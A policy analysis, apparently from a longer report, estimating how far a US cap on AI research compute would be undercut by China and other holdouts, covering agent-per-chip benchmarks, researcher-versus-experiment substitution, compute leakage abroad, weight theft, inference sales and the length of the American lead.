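An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for instance by editing code, running it and reading the results. The number of agents a chip can run depends on the chip, the size of the model and how fast each agent has to work. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, measures this with a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system and finds the most agents the system can serve at once while keeping each one above a set speed.

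In the benchmark's first results, reported by Forkast, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips ran 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each (a token is a word or part of one). That was roughly 20 times as many as Nvidia's older H200 ran. Epoch AI's power figures imply that a megawatt can power about 690 H200s, or newer Nvidia chips worth about 1,150 H100e. That works out to about 7 agents per H100e on the H200 and about 80 on the GB300. These conversions are rough because the benchmark uses measured power and Epoch AI's figures are for peak power.

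Anthropic's own figures provide a check. In September the company reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic had 1.2 million H100e of compute in December 2025, and would have had about 3 million by August if its compute grew fourfold a year, like its spending. At the benchmark's rate for the H200, 30,000 agents would need about 4,500 H100e, or 0.15% of the August total. Each agent probably needs more than that, because Anthropic's internal models are presumably larger than a model that outsiders can run in a hardware test.

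There is also a rough upper limit of 10 H100e per agent. This assumes that half of Anthropic's compute went to research and a fifth of that ran agents, which would have given the agents 300,000 H100e in total. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic also has agents on other platforms. Eth and Davidson's 2025 estimate of hundreds of thousands of copies falls in between, at roughly one copy per H100e, since the largest sites then had 100,000 to 300,000 H100e.

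The next table applies these rates to the Chinese developers' 750,000 H100e of research compute, with a fifth of it (150,000 H100e) running agents.

| Compute per agent | Basis | Agents on Chinese developers' chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 H100e | Upper limit from Anthropic's count | 15,000 |
| 1 H100e | Eth and Davidson's estimate, roughly | 150,000 |
| 0.15 H100e | Benchmark result for the H200 | 1,000,000 |

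The range is very wide, but even the lowest figure is half of what Anthropic ran on its main platform in August. A lack of chips alone would not keep China from running automated research on the scale a leading American company had reached by the summer of 2026.

At one H100e per agent, Anthropic's 30,000 agents used about 1% of its compute. An inference-only cap would have to be about that tight to bring American developers down to the Chinese level, and a much looser cap would have had no effect on this platform in August. That may change, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If Anthropic's agents multiplied at that rate, 30,000 would become nearly a million in five months, and a cap of a few percent would soon restrict them.

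The 30,000 agents don't do the work of 30,000 human researchers. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed just over 1 billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from this platform, each agent acted about once every 80 seconds and probably spent part of that time waiting for code to run. Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" only 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. In November Epoch AI tried six models, including the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

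### Older chips

The crossover calculation measures compute in H100e, which leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index includes both, and by that measure the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times.

Over the year, the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in arithmetic and 4.6-fold in agent capacity. If it started at 1 unit on each measure, the added chips contributed 1.6 units of arithmetic and 3.6 of agent capacity. Each new H100e could therefore run about 2.25 times as many agents as an average H100e from a year earlier. The average number of agents per H100e across the whole stock rose by about 77%.

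China got few of the newest foreign chips. If its chips ran only as many agents per H100e as the world's average chip did a year earlier, its 10% share of arithmetic capacity would amount to a little under 6% of agent capacity. The American share would rise to about 75%, and the crossover would fall from 5% to about 3%.

This correction is uncertain because it assumes that Chinese chips are only as good as older ones. Evidence on Huawei's chips is thin. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* reports that DeepSeek researchers found the 910C did 60% as well as an H100 at inference. ChinaTalk counts the average Huawei chip as 0.56 H100e, so the result suggests that Huawei's chips run models about as well as their arithmetic speed implies, though it is one developer's finding for one chip.

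Two other factors would raise China's share of agent capacity again. The H20s that Chinese companies bought have unusually fast memory, and the 1.2 million H100e they rent abroad are probably newer than the chips in China, since the sites in Johor and Batam added so much of their capacity in 2026. If the rented chips run agents as well as the world's new chips do, counting them would bring the Chinese share to almost 9%.

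The Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese developer using H200s instead of the newest American chips would pay about 50% more for training and between one and five times as much for inference, depending on the work. It noted that marketing claims of 30 times the H200's inference performance for the newer generation do not account for differences in price. Results like the 20-fold gap per megawatt in the agent benchmark should be discounted for the same reason. An AMD system in that benchmark ran only 3,551 agents per megawatt, but the benchmark's staff had set it up without AMD's help. Tuning may therefore explain part of the gap, and could matter as much for Huawei.

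The gap between new American chips and Chinese ones is growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful on paper as Huawei's by 2027, and Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. As the newest chips become a larger part of the American stock, the share of agent capacity in China will fall faster than its share of H100e.

### Weaker models

Developers outside the coalition would also need a model to run. They could train their own or download an open-weight model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap is larger on cyber tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

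A lag can be converted into an equivalent loss of compute. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute needed to run a model of given ability halves every six months. If so, a four-month lag is like dividing compute by 1.6, and a seven-month lag is like dividing it by 2.2. A four-month lag would lower the 5% crossover to about 3%.

That probably understates the effect of the lag, because some work needs a model of a certain ability, and more copies of a weaker model can't do it. In February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development, and by August it led 26%. A holdout with models six months behind Anthropic's could have handed almost none of that work to them in August. Some of the increase may have come from better tools and from staff learning to delegate, which a holdout could copy faster than it could train a model.

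Published models may also be a poor guide to what developers use in private. A Chinese company's best internal model could be ahead of its released one, which would shorten that company's lag. American companies hold back models too, and their lead may be larger than published comparisons suggest.

The lag of open-weight models matters most for AI Futures Project's nine-month rule on the models that companies may use for research. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a holdout could download better models for AI research than companies under the rule could use. The rule would work only if the best open-weight models fell further behind, or if the coalition persuaded developers to stop releasing them.

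### Whether more AI researchers make up for fewer experiments

The crossover treats research compute as one total, but developers have to divide it between running AI researchers and the experiments that test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a company short of experiment compute can do nearly as well with more researchers and more careful experiments. If σ is near 0, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

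Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They model the rate at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour. θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, at most 1, allows for the waste when many people work at once. F combines compute and labour, and depends on σ:

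F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. As compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that wants the most research for its money will buy more compute per researcher, and the higher σ is, the larger the increase will be. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

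The baseline model, which uses total research compute as K, gave σ = 2.58, so researchers can readily replace compute. The frontier-experiments model instead uses the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models that a company could run. This number is the company's research compute divided by its training compute. The model gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where experiments and researchers are useless without each other. The results conflict because compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, but the largest training runs grew even faster, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

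The next table shows how far apart the two results are. It gives the increase in research effort (F) when a developer multiplies its AI researchers but keeps experiment compute fixed, assuming equal weights on the two inputs and a balanced starting point.

| AI researchers multiplied by | Research effort, σ = 2.58 | Research effort, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 times | No change |
| 100 | About 35 times | No change |

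If σ is 2.58, a holdout with few chips is more dangerous than one would expect from its share of compute. Each improvement in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who find further improvements. Whitfill and Wu show that this loop can accelerate without new chips if σ and φ + λ are both above 1. Earlier research found it possible but uncertain that φ + λ is above 1. A holdout would start with fewer AI researchers than an uncapped American company, but the process would be the same.

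If σ is near 0, adding AI researchers hardly helps once a developer has enough to use all its experiment compute. Holdouts could then do research only in proportion to their experiment compute, and their progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if φ exceeded 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone would then already have set off an intelligence explosion. But in the frontier-experiments model, a cap that stopped American training runs from growing would also hold constant the compute needed for a near-frontier experiment, so a holdout that kept adding chips could run more such experiments each year.

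The value of σ also affects how much an inference-only cap would slow a company. If σ is 2.58, a company that lost most of its AI researchers could make up for much of the loss by moving the freed chips to experiments. If σ is near 0, it could not, and a cap tight enough to leave too few researchers for its experiments would slow the company almost in proportion, though a looser cap might not slow it at all.

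Neither estimate is conclusive. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent most of its research and training compute that year on research and experiments rather than final training runs, so the true ratio would be well above a third. A constant error in the ratio would not change σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this would distort the frontier-experiments result most.

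Estimates from people who study the question directly tend to fall between the two results. AI Futures Project modelled a developer that gains a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, with the same compute. Progress became only 25 times as fast, compared with more than 300 times in the baseline model with equal weights. If each tenfold increase in researchers sped up progress by the same factor, that factor would be about three.

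*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares three estimates of how many times faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood guesses about five, and it understands AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight. Anthropic's statement about its own staff implies about forty, which Redwood doubts. The higher the true number, the less progress a developer loses when a cap takes away the AIs that do its research, and the less a holdout gains by adding more of them.

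In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that such models assume enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, but that some work has to happen in sequence. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has two such bottlenecks. Experiments consist partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers need a way to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, so they may miss the same ideas.

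Trammell calls methods for overcoming these limits, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents, "parallelization technology". If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it can only sustain steady growth, automation may speed up research without causing an explosion.

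A limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel would help a country outside the coalition relative to richer rivals. If American companies were already running more AI researchers than they could coordinate, extra chips would add little, and China's smaller number might be nearly as productive. A cap would also not slow those companies until it had removed their surplus researchers. But the United States has an advantage in work that must be done in sequence, because faster chips shorten each step and China has fewer of them.

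Nobody has measured how many agents can work on AI research before adding more stops speeding it up. Trammell suggests giving groups of increasing size the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring each group's progress in a fixed time. If progress stopped rising at a few thousand agents, Chinese developers could probably run that many with a small part of their 750,000 H100e, and so could many smaller holdouts. If progress kept rising beyond a million agents, the number of chips would matter much more.

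## Whether holdouts could absorb displaced research

The estimates so far assume that research outside a coalition carries on as before when a cap takes effect. A common objection to pacing is that the research would move instead. Displaced research is research that the cap stops inside the coalition and that someone might do elsewhere. The relocation argument depends on four premises:

1. Holdouts have enough computing capacity for the displaced research, or can build it.
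2. Researchers, methods and models can move there.
3. The host governments will admit them.
4. The coalition cannot stop the move.

If all four were completely true, the cap would not reduce the world's AI research at all. If they are partly true, some of the research moves, and the leakage rate measures how much:

leakage rate = research compute added outside because of the cap ÷ research compute removed inside

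If a cap removes 10 million H100e of research and holdouts add 3 million in response, the leakage rate is 30% and the world total falls by 7 million. Research that holdouts would have done anyway doesn't count as leakage, however fast it grows.

### Switching chips that are already abroad

Holdouts could absorb displaced research most quickly by using chips that are already running. Suppose an American cap removes research compute equal to 20% of the world's stock. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the stock. If the owners of those chips switched half of them to research, they would add research compute equal to 9% of the world's stock, so leakage would be at most 45% (9 ÷ 20).

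The leakage rate falls if the cap also binds chips that American companies own abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts chips by the owner's home country, so a chip that Microsoft runs in Sweden counts as American. American cloud providers own about 80% of the world's compute, but only 72% is in the United States, so they must have at least 8 percentage points abroad. That leaves other countries with 10 points of compute that Americans don't own. Switching half of those would add 5 points, for a leakage rate of 25%. A more cautious version counts only the five largest American owners, which must have had at least 3 points abroad at the end of 2025.

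The next table also includes cases where the cap removes less. In the late-2026 estimate, a 90% cut would remove only about 13 percentage points, because American frontier developers use about 40% of the compute in the United States. If they used 60%, the same cut would remove nearly 20 points.

| Compute switched to research | Points added | Leakage if the cap removes 20 points | Leakage if it removes 13 points |
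|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all chips in other countries | 9 | 45% | 69% |
| Same, without the five largest American owners' chips | 7.5 | 38% | 58% |
| Same, without any American-owned chips | 5 | 25% | 38% |
| Only what frontier developers in those countries now use for customers | 0.45 | 2% | 3% |
| Only what Chinese frontier developers now use for customers | 1.5 | 8% | 12% |

The last two rows use the report's earlier assumptions about how much compute developers outside the United States have and how they divide it. These rows are probably closer to what would happen in the first months. Capped American developers couldn't rent the foreign chips if the cap also applied to them abroad, so someone else would have to do the research, and few foreign companies are equipped for it. The 18% may also be too high, since many of those chips were probably on their way to American buyers when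 they appeared in the customs count.

Under a cap, American companies would move chips from research to serving customers, which would lower the price of inference everywhere. A cloud company in Malaysia or France would then earn less from ordinary customers and might be more willing to rent its chips to researchers. But demand for AI output has been growing faster than supply, so the price might not fall by much.

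### Building new capacity

New data centers take much longer. Their time to power is the time from when a project has its main permits and a confirmed source of electricity to when its first chips are running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated it for large operators in ten countries, using completed and announced projects. Their figures average sites that wait for a grid connection with sites that start on their own gas turbines. The figures leave out early planning and the year or so that a 100-megawatt site needs to reach full capacity, which the last column adds.

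| Country | Months to first running chips | Months to full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, before any war delay | 22 | 34 |
| United Arab Emirates, with a six-month war delay | 28 | 40 |
| United Arab Emirates, with a one-year war delay | 34 | 46 |
| United States | 24 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 46 |
| South Korea | 40 | 52 |
| Germany | 42 | 54 |

The AI Futures Project expects that the United States could pace AI development alone for about a year. If a cap lasted that long, a site approved in the Emirates on the cap's first day would start running chips 22 months later, about ten months after the cap ended. New construction could therefore absorb displaced research only if the cap lasted longer or developers expected the cap in advance. If Congress debated a bill to impose the cap for a year and a half, developers would have most of the 22 months they need.

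Build times vary widely between projects. OpenAI's site in Abilene had its first 147 megawatts running in thirteen months, whereas the American company Colt opened a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land. The Emirates build quickly because officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. Elsewhere, operators often wait years for a grid connection. The wait is under three years in Malaysia, five to seven in Britain and up to ten in the Netherlands, according to figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues take mainly from the International Energy Agency.

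Companies can shorten the wait, perhaps by a year or more, by generating their own power. But large gas turbines now take two to three years or longer to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Companies rushing to build in holdout countries would have to compete with American projects for the same turbines.

The amount of displaced research is also a problem for holdouts. In the late-2026 estimate, a 90% cut displaces about 6.5 million H100e of American research. At 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, that would need over 5 gigawatts, enough to fill the entire planned campus near Abu Dhabi. The first part of that campus, at 200 megawatts, would hold about 4% of the displaced research.

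Cost is a weaker obstacle than time. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site in the Emirates is worth 3.5% more over its life than one in the United States, before any effect of the war. In a long war, with a one-year delay and expensive insurance, it would be worth 7.8% less. But 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, so developers could offset even the long-war penalty by paying 5% more for chips they could use for research without limits.

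### Redirecting chip deliveries

A seller can redirect a chip order much faster than a company can build a data center. Operators usually install chips at the end of construction, so the seller could send them to a different building that is ready. These deliveries matter because the world's stock of compute grows so fast. If a stock of 50 million H100e grows to 2.6 times its size in a year, it gains 80 million, and about 62 million of those would go to the United States at its recent share of new compute.

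If sellers sent 5% of the American deliveries to holdouts instead, the holdouts would gain about 3 million H100e over a year, a third of what countries other than the United States and China had in late 2026. By then the cap would be displacing about 17 million H100e, so leakage from this channel would be 18% even if buyers used every redirected chip for research.

The chips would also need about 2.5 gigawatts of available power not already committed to other chips. That is more than all of Europe's large AI data centers were due to have by the end of 2026. China is the most likely place to find that much spare power, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can make. American export controls would have to fail or change before the chips could be delivered there.

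A chip's owner matters as much as its destination. If Microsoft sent its own chips to a site abroad, a cap that followed American owners would still apply to them. Deliveries add to leakage only when a buyer outside the coalition gets the chips, and American companies would first have to give them up. They would have little reason to do that under a cap set as a share of compute, because they could earn money by serving customers and could do more research as their fleets grew. A fixed limit on research would weaken their reason to buy more chips, but not by much while customers wanted more inference than companies could supply.

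### Moving people, methods and models

Research methods would move most easily, and many have already. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* observes that China and the United States quickly pick up, or steal, most of each other's advances. Chinese companies have also developed techniques that American companies now use. Researchers who moved abroad would take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them, which is hard for any government to prevent.

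Automated research also requires a model that can do the work. Anyone with enough chips can run a model if they have its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and copying weights takes much less effort than moving a team. But the leading American companies keep their weights secret. If the cap applied to developers based on where they are headquartered, an American company couldn't escape it by copying its weights to a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi. Employees who left to start a company abroad would have to leave the weights behind. They could begin with an open-weight model, about four months behind the best closed ones, or train their own, which would take a lot of chips.

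An American company could also move its headquarters, but it would lose a lot, because most of its chips, customers and investors would remain in the United States. OpenAI alone used more compute at the end of 2025 than the sites in Johor and Batam hold, and other customers are already using those sites.

Theft is the more serious risk. IFP reports that AI companies already can't reliably stop well-resourced, state-backed groups from stealing model weights. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that companies would find it significantly harder to secure their weights if they built abroad. Konstantin Pilz, who studies AI data centers, agreed, partly because American intelligence agencies have less reach in other countries. A cap that pushed American developers to the Gulf might therefore help Chinese companies more than Gulf companies.

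### Whether host governments would admit the research

Several governments would probably welcome the data centers. Pilz said of the Gulf that there was "a lot of money just waiting there". Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* says the deals with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates would be far larger than most other AI projects if companies carried out everything they announced, though the American government had not disclosed many of the terms. Hosting brings tax revenue and some influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a host can require cloud companies to work with local partners and share expertise, which it could not require of a company serving it from another continent.

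A government that decided to accept research stopped by an American cap would come into open conflict with its main chip supplier. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* warns that the Emirates have an interest in hedging between the United States and China. Hedging could lead them to admit Chinese developers or new companies, but it also gives them a reason to avoid a break with Washington. The Emirates would probably prefer to sell computing power without asking customers what they used it for, which would let in some displaced research without an official decision.

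There is already evidence that Chinese companies train models in other countries. IFP reports a White House claim that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which IFP calls the best current Chinese model, on Nvidia GB300 chips rented in Thailand. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter controls on them, but the report came from the Financial Times.

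These cases are good evidence that hosts will rent chips to developers whom the US government wants to restrict. They are weaker evidence that the government can't stop these rentals, because they predate the November rule on foreign data centers with Chinese customers. A coalition could use the same licences to limit research, though it would have little control over chips already installed.

A developer would be most likely to find both skilled people and a friendly government in Europe, Japan or South Korea, which are also the most likely to join a coalition. If they joined, the holdouts with the most spare compute would be China and countries that depend on American chips.

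### Selling inference to holdouts

An external-inference floor would also let holdouts get around the cap by using the coalition's own data centers. Some of the outside customers that a company served under the 70/25/5 split could be AI developers in holdout countries, and they could use its model to write training code, plan experiments and analyse results. An American company's chips would then be running automated researchers for a foreign competitor while the cap stopped the company from running as many for itself.

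If a developer outside the coalition buys inference from inside it to do AI research, the leakage rate should count that as outside research, because the outside developer gets the results. A count based on where chips are would miss it. The amounts could be large. In late 2026, American frontier developers would be using about 14.4 million H100e, so the 70% used for inference would be about 10 million. Chinese developers would have about 150,000 H100e for running AI researchers, according to the earlier estimate, and could double that by buying 1.5% of the American inference.

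A large Chinese company could afford the cost. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so 150,000 H100e, which need about 120 megawatts, would cost about $3 billion a year. The developer would also charge for its model. Still, $3 billion is 3% of what Goldman Sachs expects four Chinese internet companies to invest in AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Smaller companies would find it harder to pay. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

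A floor on the share of compute used for customers would increase the amount of inference for sale. If American developers now use half of their compute for customers, a 70% floor would increase that compute by 40%. Anthropic says that Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their own research, and get around access limits with thousands of fraudulent accounts. They also use those accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. More inference for sale, at lower prices, would make both easier.

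The AI Futures Project's bans on buying AI-generated data and on training on customer data would not close this channel, because the foreign customer keeps the results. Under the nine-month rule on older models, an American company could sell its newest model months before it could use that model for its own AI research. The AI Futures Project counts the early release as an advantage, because society would have time to adapt before the model started improving its successors. But a developer in a holdout country could use the model for AI research during those months.

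The coalition could require sellers to refuse to run AI research for customers outside it. Auditors would then have to judge what customers were doing, which would be hard if a customer split its work among many accounts. Sellers could instead block whole countries, but buyers there could go through intermediaries, as they do for chips.

A direct cap on research inference, without a floor, would send less inference abroad because companies wouldn't have to sell more. But they could move the freed chips to training and experiments, so the coalition would lose some of the slowdown.

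The harm from the sales depends partly on whether extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, which is unsettled. During a full pause, the models on sale would also stop improving, so the purchases would help a holdout catch up with the frontier more than get ahead of it.

### How long the American lead would last

Holdouts could also catch up without absorbing any displaced research, by continuing their own while American companies slowed down. Only China seems able to do this within a few years. Published estimates of how far it is behind the United States are fairly similar, but their sources differ on what would change the gap.

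| Source | American lead in 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | China catches up in about a year if the United States halts |
| IFP | About 8 months | Over 2 years at best, with tighter controls and less distillation |
| Anthropic | At least several months | 12–24 months by 2028 if loopholes close; a few months if they don't |

According to the AI Futures Project, China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need a year to cover that gap if American progress stopped. Chinese companies distill American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, so they would have less to learn from and their own progress would slow. Covering the gap in a year implies that China alone would advance at a third to two thirds of the present American pace.

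The same reasoning can be extended to a cap that slows American companies without stopping them. Let g be the American lead in months, u the American pace under the cap as a fraction of its normal pace, and a the pace China would keep up with no American progress to learn from. If China's pace rises in a straight line from a, when the United States has halted, to the full American pace when there is no cap, the time until China catches up is

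T = g ÷ [a × (1 − u)]

The table uses a six-month lead. In the middle column, China alone would progress at half the normal American pace, and in the last column its pace doesn't depend on American progress.

| American pace under the cap | Months to catch up, China half as fast alone | Months to catch up, China independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (halt) | 12 | 6 |
| 25% | 16 | 8 |
| 50% | 24 | 12 |
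| 75% | 48 | 24 |

Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, expect China to catch up within about six months of an American pause, as in the last column. The AI Futures Project's estimate matches the middle column. In this rough model, China would take twice as long to catch up in either case if a cap halved American progress instead of halting it.

It is unclear how much Chinese AI progress depends on American progress. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the American lead, but the industry has an interest in a high figure, and nobody has published a good independent one. *America First*, a blog essay on whether the United States could pace AI alone, suggests that slowing American models might slow everyone if Chinese progress follows theirs. The essay calls this speculation, finds little evidence beyond a few social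 media posts, and calls for measurements of how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. Chinese companies' own contributions to model design are evidence against the strongest version of the claim.

There is also reason to think a year is too long. A halt would not remove the American models already on sale, and a cap with an inference floor would increase their use. Chinese companies could keep learning from those models until they matched them, and would lose the benefit only when they tried to go further. The AI Futures Project's estimate may allow for this, but it comes without a calculation.

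Theft could end the lead much sooner than any of these figures. If a Chinese group stole the weights of the best American model, China would have it within days, whatever the pace of research. The AI Futures Project uses this to argue for pacing, because companies that race to build superhuman AI with poor security may be building it for China as well, and slowing down to improve security could give them a larger lead at the most dangerous stage. The argument is plausible only if companies do improve their security, which a cap on research inference doesn't require.

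IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and that tighter chip controls could raise this to well over a hundred times, extending the US lead by several months. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years, compared with IFP's eight months. Distillation could explain the difference, since adding the seven months IFP attributes to it would bring IFP's figure to fifteen months.

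Astral Codex Ten also argues that safety rules hardly affect the race. It estimates that the rules under discussion when it was written would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training, which would shrink a model from ten times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times. Selling China advanced chips, by contrast, could cut a thirtyfold American advantage in new compute to less than twofold. The comparison is fair for rules on disclosure and testing, but not for a cap that removes 90% of research compute, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to rough parity. The essay accepts that the worry about China would become valid if rules slowed American AI substantially just as China solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. A strict cap would meet the first condition immediately.

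The United States could lift the cap if China came too close. Capped companies would still have their chips and could move them back to research, and the AI Futures Project counts on this to keep China from overtaking. The American government would need to notice China's progress in time, though. Chinese companies used to publish most of their best models, but Anthropic reports that they now seem to be keeping them private. If a Chinese company's internal model were several months ahead of its public one, the United States could lose much of a six-month lead before there was any public evidence of it.
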